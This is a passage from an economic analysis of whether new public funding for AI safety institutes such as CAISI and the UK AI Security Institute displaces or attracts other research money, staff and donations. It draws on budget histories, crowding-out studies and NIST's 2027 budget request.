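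NIH's spending outside Alzheimer's also grew, from just under $30 billion in 2015 to about $44 billion in 2023, but this does not settle the displacement rate. If Congress would have given NIH the same total without the campaign, other medical research lost the full $3.2 billion a year, even though its budget rose. If the campaign added the full $3.2 billion to NIH's total, other research lost nothing. A rate near one is hard to believe, because Congress approved much of this money specifically for Alzheimer's, but the budget figures do not rule out a rate of, say, one half.

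### The Cures Act and the brain programme

Congress seldom says which programme will pay for another, but it did in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Congress promised NIH $4.8 billion over ten years for named programmes, including cancer and brain research, and promised another $1.5 billion for opioid treatment and the drug regulator. To help pay for this, it took $3.5 billion from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which supports work such as vaccination programmes, and ordered the sale of oil from the national reserve.

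The $3.5 billion cut to the fund gives a displacement rate of about 0.56 for the act's $6.3 billion if all public spending is counted. The rate is close to zero if only research is counted, because the fund mostly paid for services. The 0.56 figure also assumes that Congress would otherwise have left the $3.5 billion in the fund. Congress might well have taken it for another purpose, since it had already taken $6.25 billion from the same fund in 2012, mainly to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients.

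The act also led to displacement that was not set out in its text. The BRAIN Initiative, an NIH programme that develops tools for studying the brain, received regular yearly appropriations as well as money from the act on a fixed schedule.

| BRAIN Initiative, $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act | 100 | 152 | 450 | 172 | 91 |
| Regular appropriations | 460 | 468 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
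| Total | 560 | 620 | 680 | 402 | 321 |

In 2023 the Cures Act's contribution to the programme rose by $298 million, and Congress cut the programme's regular funding by $238 million. If regular funding would otherwise have stayed level, the displacement rate within the programme was 0.80. But total funding had also risen by $60 million the year before. If Congress would have added another $60 million in 2023 without the increase in Cures Act money, that increase added nothing to the total and the displacement rate was one.

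When the act's contribution fell by $278 million the next year, Congress did not restore the regular money. The programme lost the full amount, a 40% cut, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Mesa (2025) noted in *Establishing a baseline* that the programme's budget had shrunk by more than half in two years. NIH also stopped accepting applications for one group of BRAIN grants.

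Dieleman and Hanlon left open whether governments restore their own spending when health aid falls, and in this case Congress did not restore its own. BRAIN is only one programme, and Congress was holding down spending in general in 2024, which may partly explain the missing money. Still, any safety institute that receives a large temporary sum could face the same problem. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million for three years and dropped its regular $10 million, the institute could end up with nothing in the fourth year.

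### Local projects in the Energy Department

In the mid-2000s, members of Congress requested many local projects within the Energy Department's renewable-energy programmes. Because Congress paid for them out of the programmes' existing budgets, the department had less for the research it had planned. Newspapers reported that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado was $28 million short in 2006, largely for this reason, and laid off 32 people. Shortly before President George W. Bush visited the laboratory to promote renewable energy, the department transferred $5 million to it to rehire them.

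The $5 million reversed the layoffs, but it had to come from elsewhere in the department. An analyst checking the laboratory's staff numbers a month later would have found no sign of displacement. The other $23 million of the shortfall received no such publicity, and the researchers whose projects shrank because of it would have been much harder to identify.

NIST's laboratories, by contrast, hardly gained or lost when local projects left their research account and returned, probably because Congress had enlarged the account to hold the projects. If the account that funds a safety earmark did not grow by at least the amount of the new line, the Energy Department is the better guide to the earmark's effect on other research.

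### General AI budgets in Britain and the United States

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI from 2026 to 2030, its biggest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about 4% of UKRI's £38.6 billion for the period, and averages £400 million a year. The announcement calls the sum a record but gives no earlier figure, so the increase could be much smaller than £1.6 billion. The sum includes up to £173 million for projects ministers had already announced, as well as work UKRI will do on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which may still change.

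The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) expects UKRI's budget to be broadly flat after inflation in the later years of the period. If so, any real growth in AI research funding in those years has to come at the expense of other research. The analysis also explains that this loss is difficult to trace because UKRI's figures from 2026/27 include programmes it manages for DSIT, but its figure for 2025/26 does not. A research council's budget may therefore appear to rise only because the council has taken over one of these programmes.

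The AI money probably affects some kinds of research more than others. Kendall (2025), a letter from the science secretary to a parliamentary committee, divides most of UKRI's budget into more than £14 billion for curiosity-driven research, £8 billion for government priorities and £7 billion for innovative companies. If UKRI counted all £1.6 billion as a government priority, it would take up a fifth of that category and compete most closely with energy or health projects there. If UKRI instead treats some of it as curiosity-driven research, a mathematician could keep the same grant under a new label.

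The link between gain and loss is more explicit in the United States. Michael Kratsios told the House science committee in July 2026 that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science and take the money from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that he also expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. If the $5 billion comes entirely from existing research budgets, it adds nothing to total public research spending, which means a displacement rate of one. How much it adds to AI research depends on how much the agencies already planned to spend in that field. The expected fall in total funding is a separate matter, because the administration wanted deep cuts to these agencies anyway.

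The losses may never appear in a budget line. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants. He said he did not know the details, and nothing shows that the AI pledge caused the delay. But an agency can shift its priorities by leaving some grants unissued, and the scientists who would have received them may attribute the loss to administrative delays.

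Both budgets are mainly for using and developing AI, so they are weak evidence of how much other spending a safety line displaces. CAISI's $10 million is 0.2% of the $5 billion American pledge. An agency can find $10 million in unfilled posts or unspent contracts, but not $5 billion. UKRI lists responsible and trustworthy AI among its six priorities, but the announcement gives no amount for it.

Britain's AI Security Institute competes for money within DSIT's spending limit, which also covers UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency's yearly budget will rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30, an increase more than three times the institute's budget. A minister who thinks of AI as one subject may also refuse an increase for safety because AI for science has just received a large one. General AI funding is therefore not a reliable sign that safety funding will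 follow.

### When a popular theme enlarges the total

The more hopeful view is that a popular cause brings in money that other causes share, and NIH's history offers some support for it. In 1955 Congress renamed the National Microbiological Institute the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Both Congress and disease advocates expected the new name to help the institute's funding. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, opposed creating ever more institutes but admitted that NIH gained politically and financially from the enthusiasm of each one's supporters.

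In 2012 patient groups were close to winning a bill that would have directed $888 million over five years to pancreatic cancer research and awareness. Scientists objected, and its sponsors removed the earmarks before it passed. Hughes (2013), in *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics*, quotes Varmus's prediction that if the original bill had passed, every other group would have asked for the same: "And then we have chaos." But Best describes much the same competition among groups as the reason the budget grew.

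Who is right probably depends on whether more money is available. Hughes argued that advocacy becomes zero-sum when research budgets shrink. Frank Lichtenberg, an economist she interviewed, thought that across-the-board cuts might leave the balance among diseases largely unchanged. The two claims are compatible, because cutting everything by the same percentage would reduce funding for every disease without rewarding the best advocates. But exempting one disease would mean deeper cuts for the others.

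NIH could also grow without taking money from physics or military research, because different appropriations subcommittees funded them (Brookings, 2023). When Congress gave NIH more money, the programme that lost out was often not a research programme. NIST, CAISI's parent, shares a subcommittee with NASA and the National Science Foundation, so an increase for NIST is much more likely to take money from other scientists.

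Of these cases, Alzheimer's research best fits the hopeful view that one programme's gain need not be another's loss, since its funding and the rest of NIH's grew together for eight years. The Cures Act fits partly, because it brought in research money from outside the research budget, at some cost to public health. But Congress later used that money to replace regular funding for brain research. The Energy Department's projects don't fit at all, and neither does the American AI pledge if Kratsios's description of its funding is accurate.

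AI safety in 2026 looks more like the last two. The administration wants to increase CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's laboratories, and Britain has already fixed DSIT's spending limits for several years. Advocates could still argue that concern about AI will persuade Congress to give the whole subcommittee more money. They would need evidence that appropriators raised the allocation because of AI, such as a statement from a committee chair or a draft allocation from before the campaign. Without such evidence, if a safety line is won after the allocation is fixed, an estimate of the displacement rate for public research should start close to one. The rate for safety work can be far lower, because most of the research that loses money has nothing to do with safety.

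## How companies, donors and researchers respond to public research money

An AI safety institute's money can raise or lower what companies, foundations and researchers spend themselves, because they do not share a fixed budget with the institute. A company may drop safety work once the government does it, or start work that it would not have begun alone.

### Grants to companies

Public money replaces company money when a firm would have paid for the research anyway. It attracts company money when it pays for a laboratory that later projects can share, produces knowledge that other firms use, or funds a good project that no investor would finance. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results and found that public money on balance replaced private money in 11 of them. These were nine of the 19 results for firms or parts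 of firms, but only two of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

The industry and country results are probably too favourable. A promising technology attracts government and company money at the same time, just as Boston's road tunnel attracted both federal and state money. Public spending can also push up researchers' pay, which raises what companies spend without adding research. David and colleagues thought it more useful to learn when public money replaces private money than to draw a single answer from their count.

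Comparisons between funded and unfunded firms can also be biased, because agencies choose which firms to fund. If they choose the strongest applicants, the comparison overstates the effect of the grants, since those firms would have attracted more investment anyway. A useful grant can look useless if agencies favor firms that can't raise money elsewhere. A reliable estimate needs differences in public funding that are unrelated to firms' prospects, such as those between applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a grant.

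Two economists looked for such differences in the same American programme and reached opposite results. The programme, Small Business Innovation Research, is itself an earmark, since large federal agencies must reserve a share of their research budgets for it. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, concluded that its grants displaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. He relied on the size of the budgets for which each firm could compete, because an agency with more to spend makes more awards whatever the applicants are like. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, he puts the fall in firms' own research spending at about $530,000 for each award of about $500,000, a displacement rate of 1.06.

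His test statistic implies a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.0, so the true rate could be far from one. The estimate also comes from only 81 observations, all of publicly traded companies, because only those had to publish their research spending. The budgets are also not quite random. Firms in different fields compete for different agencies' money, and something else in a field may have changed how much its firms spent on research.

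*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) uses the Energy Department's rankings of applicants to compare narrow winners with narrow losers. A first-stage award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) puts the chance at 10% without an award and 19% with one. The effect was stronger for firms that had trouble raising money.

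These results conflict less than they seem to. Wallsten studied the larger second-stage grants, and Howell also found that those had almost no effect. In an NBER overview of her work, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, she writes that awards seem to crowd out private investment at larger firms that win many of them. In Wallsten's data, 61 of 513 firms had won more than ten awards in three years. Howell's results don't yield a displacement rate comparable to Wallsten's, because she measured money from investors and he measured the firm's own research budget.

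The effect of an AI safety grant therefore depends heavily on the recipient's size and finances. A start-up that builds tools for testing AI models resembles the firms that first-stage grants helped in Howell's study. A leading AI developer can raise money easily, so a grant for safety work there would probably replace money it had already planned to spend.

The terms of an award also affect whether private money follows. Howell and her co-authors compared two kinds of competition in the US Air Force's part of the programme. Winning a competition where firms could propose anything useful raised their chance of later venture capital, while winning one with a narrowly specified topic had no measurable effect. An institute that orders a narrowly defined safety test may get the test it wanted, but much private money is unlikely to follow.

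### Defence research

Defence budgets provide chance variation on a much larger scale. They change because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the prospects of particular industries, and a rise always brings more research money to aerospace than to textiles. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used this pattern to study 26 industries in mostly rich OECD countries over 23 years. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6% more privately funded research. For American aerospace in 2002, they estimate that $3,026 million of defence research brought in $1,948 million of private research, or 64 cents per public dollar. This is a displacement rate of −0.64 for company research.

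The result is good evidence that public research money can add to private research in the same industry, but it is hard to apply to a safety institute. Some of the private money may have come from firms preparing to sell to the armed forces. David and colleagues describe an earlier study by Frank Lichtenberg in which the apparent effect of public research money disappeared once he allowed for the large amount of research that government purchases require. CAISI doesn't buy anything on a scale that would make companies invest to win its orders.

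Percentage estimates from one industry also apply poorly to industries with a different ratio of private to public spending. If companies and the government spend equal amounts on research, and 10% more public money leads to 5% more private money, each extra public dollar adds 50 cents of private money. If companies spend 100 times as much as the government, the same percentages imply $50 per public dollar. Private spending on AI research is so much larger than the institutes' budgets that this calculation would give absurdly large answers.

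### The claim that £1 brings in £2

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) claims in *The value of public R&D* (2025) that each pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research money on average in the long run. It takes the figure from Oxford Economics' *The relationship between public and private R&D funding* (2020), a study the government commissioned.

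Oxford Economics compared public and private research spending across OECD countries over several decades. It estimated that an extra pound of public research spending brings in £0.41 to £0.74 of private money in the same year and £1.96 to £2.34 in the long run. Most of the long-run total arrives by the fifth year and nearly all of it within about 15 years. A claim that each pound spent this year brings in £2 therefore includes money that companies may not spend until the late 2030s.

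The range of £1.96 to £2.34 only shows how much the estimate varies across eight preferred versions of one approach. Other studies of the same question have produced quite different estimates, so the figure is less certain than the narrow range suggests.

| Estimate | Private research money per public pound |
|---|---|
| Figure in official use before 2015 | £0.85 |
| Study for the business department, 2015 | £1.13 to £1.60 |
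| Oxford Economics, same year | £0.41 to £0.74 |
| Oxford Economics, long run | £1.96 to £2.34 |
| National Centre for Universities and Business, short term | £0.60 to £1.10 |
| National Centre for Universities and Business, long term | £3.09 to £4.02 |

The first two figures come from *BIS may be understating the returns on investing in R&D* (2015), published by the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE). The last two come from the National Centre for Universities and Business (NCUB). DSIT knows of the higher estimate but is keeping the £2 figure until it has more robust long-term data. That figure is cautious compared with other recent estimates, but it is still more than double the official figure used before 2015.

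None of these figures is about AI safety. Oxford Economics tried to estimate separate rates for different industries but could not get robust results. It also could not tell whether money for universities and research councils brings in more or less than money for businesses. Its estimates varied widely between countries, from £1.21 in Spain to £3.16 in Japan, and it advises caution in using its results for future policy.

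DSIT uses the £2 figure as an input to a broader estimate that £1 of public money spent on civil research yields £8 in net benefits. It warns that the £8 applies only to large, varied portfolios that represent British public research as a whole, and it doesn't use the figure for individual programmes. The same caution applies to the £2, so the evidence doesn't support doubling the AI Security Institute's £60 million a year to claim that it brings in £120 million of private money.

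Even if companies spent the extra £120 million, it might not go to safety. A developer that learns from the institute how to make a model harder to misuse may then sell the model to more customers and spend the revenue on making it more capable. All of that spending counts as private research in the official figure. The displacement rate would be −2 if all company research is counted, but it could be zero if only safety research is counted.

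Companies may pay for the extra research by cutting other investment, such as machinery, so DSIT also subtracts an estimate of what that investment would have earned.

### Tests that developers might run themselves

An AI institute mostly affects developers by testing their models, and a free test can save a developer the cost of running its own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities found by AISI in documents published with recent models. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also pays for AI safety research.) The developers evidently had not fixed those vulnerabilities through their own testing by the time AISI looked. It is harder to say whether they would have found them later or paid a contractor to look.

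Public testing can also lead a developer to spend more if it finds problems. For example, an institute might spend £1 million testing a model. The developer might then cancel £400,000 of outside tests that covered the same ground and spend £900,000 fixing what the institute found. The displacement rate is 0.4 if it counts only testing. If it counts all safety work, the rate is −0.5, because the developer's spending has risen by £500,000.

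The second figure depends on the developer choosing to fix the problem. No federal office or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and Transformer reports that CAISI's tests had little influence on the government's decision in 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. A test that developers ignore brings in no private safety work, though it may still replace some. Public testing is most likely to add to total safety work where the institute can do what a developer can't, such as use classified knowledge of weapons. It is most likely to displace private work where the developer already has a large team running similar tests and only needs an outside organization's name on the report.

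Small suppliers, such as companies that sell model evaluations, could also lose customers if the government offers the service for free. If the institute instead hires these companies, the same appropriation could help them grow, as first-stage grants did for the energy start-ups Howell studied.

### Grants to charities

Many AI safety researchers work at charities, which receive grants from foundations and gifts from individuals. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much a charity can spend, so they give a dollar less for every tax dollar it receives. Most donors also get some satisfaction from giving, which weakens this effect. However, the charities' own actions matter more than donors' motives.

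*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) describes the economist James Andreoni's work with Abigail Payne on more than 8,000 American charities. For each dollar a charity received in government grants, private donations to it fell by about 75 cents. About 70% of that fall, or roughly 52 cents, came from charities putting less effort into fundraising. Many charities stop raising money once they reach a target for the year, and a grant brings them closer to it.

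Donors who know less about a charity may give more when it receives a government grant. Andreoni and Payne (2013) studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities that provide social and community services and found that total private income fell by 83 to 98 cents per grant dollar. But tax-receipted gifts, most of them from individuals, would have risen if the charities had kept up their fundraising, perhaps because people took the government's approval as a sign of quality. Foundations and other charities, which already know a good deal about the organisations they support, gave less. This accounted for about a third of the overall fall.

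That last finding is the most relevant because AI safety depends heavily on a few well-informed foundations. A foundation that has followed a research group for years learns little when the group wins a public grant, except that the group now needs the foundation's money less.

Comparing winners with applicants that narrowly missed out again gives more encouraging results. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications by British charities for large grants from lottery revenue. A panel scored the applications and then met to choose among them, so some charities lost to others with similar scores. Winners' total income rose relative to that of those losers and stayed higher after the year of the award, and the data pointed to crowding in. The evidence was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year. Charities usually applied for money to start a distinct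 new activity, which leaves less existing support for anyone to withdraw. A small safety charity that seeks public money for a new project is more like these winners than the Canadian welfare charities.

All these studies track money only as far as the charity that receives it, but an estimate for AI safety also has to track where displaced donations go. Suppose a safety charity wins a $1 million public grant and stops asking a foundation for $750,000. If the foundation has a fixed budget for AI safety, it will probably give that money to another safety group, and the displacement rate is then zero for the field even though it is 0.75 for the charity. If the foundation chooses freely among causes, the money may go to malaria research, and the rate for the field is then also 0.75. Which case applies depends on the foundation's internal budget, which isn't in the charity's accounts.

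A rule requiring charities to keep up their private income might be impossible to meet if donors had withdrawn because of the grant. Andreoni and Payne (2011) point out that it is feasible when the charity has simply stopped asking for donations. They suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. For a safety charity, that could mean showing that it had submitted as many foundation applications as before.

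### When federal research money falls

Howell and four co-authors linked people employed on research grants at 22 American universities to their later patents, publications and jobs. When federal funding for a field fell, some of its researchers moved to private funders. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, and they published less, especially in basic research.

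Private money had replaced some of the federal money, though the NBER overview doesn't give the amount. The private money came with conditions, because companies often want to own the results. Public money for AI safety may remove such conditions when it replaces private money. Suppose a university group gives up a $500,000 contract with an AI developer for a public grant of the same size. The displacement rate for its budget is one, but other laboratories may now be able to read the results, a gain that doesn't show up in a count of dollars.

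The National Science Foundation grants delayed in 2026 could support a similar comparison for AI safety. A researcher could follow groups whose approved grants came late and similar groups whose money arrived on time, and check how often foundations or companies provided funding. If a foundation covers a delay, that is partial evidence of what it would have funded without the public programme.

### Joint programmes with foundations

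Some public programmes for AI safety research also receive money from private partners. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, has outside funders. The National Science Foundation ran its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Whether a public programme brought in its partner's share depends on what the partner would have funded otherwise, though advocates can easily present that share as money the programme attracted.

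In the hypothetical cases below, a government puts $10 million into a joint safety programme and a foundation puts in $5 million. The government takes its share from money that was not going to safety work.

| What the foundation would have done without the programme | Safety spending without it ($ million) | Safety spending with it ($ million) | Additional ($ million) | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
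| Given the $5 million to another cause | 0 | 15 | 15 | −0.5 |
| Given the $5 million to other safety research | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Run a $12 million safety programme of its own | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0.7 |

The headline total is $15 million in every row. The second row is the best starting assumption for a foundation with an established AI safety programme, since it would probably have spent the money on safety anyway. The first row is more plausible for a partner new to the field. The third is worth considering when a foundation had already drawn up a similar call for proposals before the government joined. The Canadian results provide some evidence that this outcome can occur, because foundations cut their giving after a government grant, but those results concern grants to individual charities rather than programmes that a foundation helped to design.

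Donors may also have influenced public spending. A foundation can offer $5 million on condition that an agency contributes $10 million. If the agency agrees because of the offer, the foundation has redirected $10 million of public money from whatever else the agency would have funded. The agency may then report that it brought in $5 million of private money, and the foundation may report that it brought in $10 million of public money. Adding the two claims gives $15 million of extra safety research, which can only be right if neither would have spent anything on safety without the other.

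Another risk is that funders relabel existing spending as new. American states give tax credits to "angel" investors, individuals who put money into young companies. Howell and her co-authors found that the credits raised the number of such investments by about 18% without any apparent increase in high-tech start-ups or jobs. One reason was that company insiders and entrepreneurs' relatives began to claim the credit for investments they would have made anyway. A foundation could likewise count a grant it had already planned as its contribution to a joint programme.

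Even in the case shown in the second row, a joint programme can give the foundation an agency's reviewers and access to university scientists who might never have applied to it directly, but the foundation may lose speed and some control over what it funds. The table leaves out these effects, which change how useful each dollar is but not the total spent.

To find out which row applies, an analyst can ask for the foundation's safety budget from before talks began and a list of grants it postponed or dropped afterwards. If the foundation later funded many of the narrowly rejected applicants on its own, it had money and interest to spare, and would probably have supported some of the winners as well.

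### Money that raises pay

Researchers take years to train, so if governments spend more on research before more researchers are available, part of the money goes into higher pay. In a 1998 study of American data, the economist Austan Goolsbee found that increases in public research spending significantly raised the average pay of scientists and engineers, as David and colleagues report. He suggested that a major fraction of the money was a windfall for people already doing research. The higher pay also made researchers more expensive for companies, which pushed out some private research.

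For example, if total spending on a field rises by 10% and pay rises by 6%, the field can afford less than 4% more research time. A private laboratory whose payroll did not change can afford almost 6% less. If that laboratory raises its budget to keep its staff, an economist who looks only at dollars may record the increase as crowding in. This is why David and colleagues think figures for whole economies overstate how much research public money adds. Estimates such as DSIT's £2 are open to the same objection.

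Grants can raise pay even without a shortage of researchers. In *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, Howell and Brown compared firms that narrowly won the Energy Department's small-business grants with firms that narrowly missed them. Winning raised average earnings. The gains went to employees who had been there before the award, and those who had stayed longest gained the most. Howell's explanation is that young firms short of cash had promised their staff better pay later. The grants also increased employment, so the money did not go only to existing staff. But part of a public grant to a small AI testing company may pay for work its employees have already done.

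CAISI itself is unlikely to raise pay much, because companies already outbid it for the testing experts Kratsios wants to recruit. A government institute that pays below the market rate attracts people through the work, and the main risk is that they leave other safety jobs to join. Grants and contracts can raise pay more, because the universities and companies that win them can compete for the same few specialists.

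### Twenty specialists, twelve of them already in the field

A hypothetical institute hires 20 specialists, 12 of whom would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere. Its annual report will show 20 new safety staff. If the old employers of those 12 do not replace them, the number of people working on safety rises by only eight, and the displacement rate measured in people is 12 out of 20, or 0.6.

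The number of additional people rises if the old employers replace some of the staff they lose. If they fill half of the 12 posts, they hire six people. Some of those will also come from safety jobs, which leaves further vacancies. If 60% of replacements always come from other safety work and employers always fill half of their vacancies, the first round brings in 2.4 newcomers (40% of six), the next brings in 0.72, and so on, for a total of about 3.4. Together with the original eight, that makes about 11.4 additional people.

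| Share of vacated safety posts that employers fill | Additional safety specialists | Displacement rate, in people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.6 |
| Half | 11.4 | 0.43 |
| All | 20 | 0 |

The last row applies only when there are enough willing newcomers to fill every post, which may take years in a field where training is slow. The first row is usually more accurate in a new institute's first year.

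The displacement rate in dollars can be very different from the rate in people. Suppose the institute spends $250,000 on each of its 20 specialists, or $5 million in total, while the 12 who came from safety teams at AI companies had cost their employers $500,000 each. If the companies leave those posts empty and spend the savings outside safety, they cut safety spending by $6 million. The rate in dollars is then 1.2, and total safety spending falls by $1 million, even though eight more people work on safety. If the 12 had instead come from safety charities that spent the saved salaries on computing for other safety projects, the rate in dollars would be zero. An analyst should therefore report people and money separately when an institute spends mainly on scarce staff.

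Publicly known appointments include both people who already worked on AI safety and people who may be new to it. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI and would very likely have stayed in the field anyway. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, then removed him after four days. AISI's interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Someone with that background may be new to AI safety, in which case the appointment took staff from intelligence work rather than from other safety work. These are senior appointments, so they are weak evidence about the specialists who run most of the tests.

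Where someone works also affects what they can achieve. A researcher who leaves a developer for CAISI may lose early access to models and the chance to change them before release. They may gain access to several developers' models and to officials. A person who moves from one safety job to another counts as fully displaced in the table, but the move could still do a lot of good, or do harm.

Kratsios's "tours of duty" would send specialists back to companies after a few years, perhaps with a better understanding of security threats. Displacement from company safety teams would then be temporary, and the companies might gain from training the government had paid for. But if the institute replaced each departing specialist with another from the same teams, the companies would always be short of 12 people.

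The figure of 12 is the hardest to obtain for a real institute. New staff can say what other offers they had, but they may overstate how committed they were to the field or not know what they would have done. A better method, borrowed from Howell's comparison of grant applicants, would be for the institute to rank its final candidates and check a year later where those who narrowly missed a post are working. If 60% of them are in safety jobs, about 12 of the 20 people it hired would probably have had one without the institute.

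## Estimating displacement for a single appropriation

Nobody has published a displacement rate for a budget line like CAISI's, so an analyst has to estimate one from budget documents, interviews and results from similar settings. The analyst needs to choose a baseline before looking at the cuts, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that gives the answer they hoped for.

1. Fix the account of spending in which to count displacement.
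2. Write down what each line would have received without the increase, and why.
3. Find the tightest total that officials had already fixed when they agreed to the increase.
4. Look for a document that names what paid for it.
5. Compare neighbouring lines with the average change in the account.
6. Ask budget staff what they traded for it.
7. Combine the answers with rates from comparable settings.

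The administration's 2027 request for NIST, for example, would raise CAISI's budget by $17.0 million, to $28.0 million, but cut the laboratory funding that includes it by $114.7 million, or 13.6%.

### Two readings of the 2027 request

NIST's laboratory funding is the natural starting point because it is the narrowest published total that includes both CAISI and most of the work it might displace. The baseline depends on how the White House budget office arrived at $729.2 million for the laboratories.

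If the budget office fixed the laboratory total first, CAISI would have shared in the cut without its increase. A proportional cut would have left it about $9.5 million, so giving it $28.0 million takes about $18.5 million from the other laboratory lines. Those lines lose what CAISI gains, so the displacement rate is 1. If the budget office instead raised the total by $17.0 million to make room for a larger CAISI, the total would have been $712.2 million without the raise. The other lines get the same amount either way, so the rate is 0.

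| $ million | All laboratories | CAISI | Other laboratory lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 843.9 | 11.0 | 832.9 |
| 2027 request | 729.2 | 28.0 | 701.2 |
| Without the increase, if the total came first | 729.2 | 9.5 | 719.7 |
| Without the increase, if the budget office raised the total | 712.2 | 11.0 | 701.2 |

The choice of average hardly affects the first reading. The request would cut the whole appropriations bill by 9.0%, according to the Congressional Research Service. A cut of that size would have left CAISI $10.0 million. The request would cut the Department of Commerce by 17.8%, excluding the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the administration wants to move into the department. A cut of that size would have left CAISI $9.0 million.

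The second reading assumes that CAISI would have kept its $11.0 million while the rest of the budget shrank. If it had received a proportional share of $712.2 million instead, it would have had $9.3 million, and the rate would be about 0.1. The budget office may also have covered only part of the increase. If it added $8.5 million and left NIST to cover the rest, the rate would be about 0.5.

A displacement rate of 0 for the laboratories would not mean that total public research spending grew by $17.0 million. The administration wanted to cut $7.5 billion from the bill that funds NIST, so it may have taken the money from another science agency.

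### Looking for a named offset

In its 2027 submission, NIST lists a $105,000 reduction at its Manufacturing USA programme "to Offset Inflationary Costs", but no reduction to offset the $16.1 million expansion of CAISI. This is slight evidence that the expansion adds to total spending, since an agency that labels such a small offset might have labelled a large one too.

The stated reasons for the other cuts are less helpful. NIST justifies the reductions in quantum science, biotechnology, communications and cybersecurity with the same sentence, which cites cost-effectiveness and the need to invest in priorities among "critical and emerging technologies". AI is one of those technologies, so the sentence could describe a transfer to CAISI. But so are quantum science and biotechnology, and NIST uses the sentence to justify cutting them.

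Staff do not appear to move from one field to another. CAISI's expansion adds 34 positions, while the cuts to the other laboratory lines fall on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment and remove no positions. About $12.3 million of the $29.5 million programme cut in quantum science comes from grants, so some of the people who would lose funding work outside NIST.

News reports often mention an increase and a cut in the same sentence, which implies that the cut funds the increase. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes funding as shifting from cybersecurity, standards and tax enforcement to AI and quantum research, among other things. That may be true of the federal budget as a whole, but NIST's own quantum funding falls by almost a third. An analyst should count an offset as named only if an official document links a specific cut to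 a specific increase.

### Comparing the neighbouring lines

If one laboratory programme had paid for CAISI, it should have lost noticeably more than the average.

| Laboratory line, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including CAISI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | +30% | +43% |
| Measurement services | 78.9 | 78.9 | 80.2 | +2% | +2% |
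| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3% | −3% |
| Communications | 47.2 | 47.2 | 43.1 | −9% | −9% |
| Neutron research | 55.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | −15% | −18% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 44.9 | 43.4 | 35.9 | −17% | −20% |
| Resilience and fire | 52.8 | 51.2 | 42.2 | −18% | −20% |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | 309.9 | 253.1 | 204.5 | −19% | −34% |
| Exploratory research | 26.4 | 25.4 | 20.0 | −21% | −24% |
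| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | −31% | 0% |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 | −34% | −8% |
| Total | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | −14% | −15% |

The request would return quantum science to its 2025 budget by removing exactly the $28.0 million it gained in 2026. Biotechnology shows nearly the same pattern. Compared with 2026 budgets, these cuts appear to fund a larger CAISI, but the simplest explanation is that the administration did not want to keep the 2026 increases, which would have been true with or without a larger CAISI.

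Fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, has lost the most since 2025, at $105.4 million. More than half of that loss came in 2026, when CAISI's budget line was flat. Under a fixed total, some of CAISI's $17.0 million could still have gone to metrology instead, but the pattern of cuts does not show that metrology in particular lost money to CAISI.

### A match between two requests

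The total requests for the research account are a better clue. The administration requested $707.159 million for 2026 (NIST, 2025) and $729.159 million for 2027, an increase of exactly $22.0 million. The 2027 request had looked like a decrease because Federal Budget IQ implied a 2026 figure of about $757 million, which the NIST figure corrects.

NIST's AI line in the 2027 request is also exactly $22.0 million higher than in 2025. If the 2026 request held AI at its 2025 level of $51.0 million, the other laboratory lines would total $656.159 million in both the 2026 and 2027 requests. The budget office could have produced that result by adding money for AI to its previous plan, as in the second reading.

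The identical figures do not prove that the earmark added to spending. The budget office may have decided to give the laboratories $22.0 million more and let NIST choose where to spend it. In that case, the money could otherwise have gone to quantum science or metrology, and the displacement rate would be 1.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

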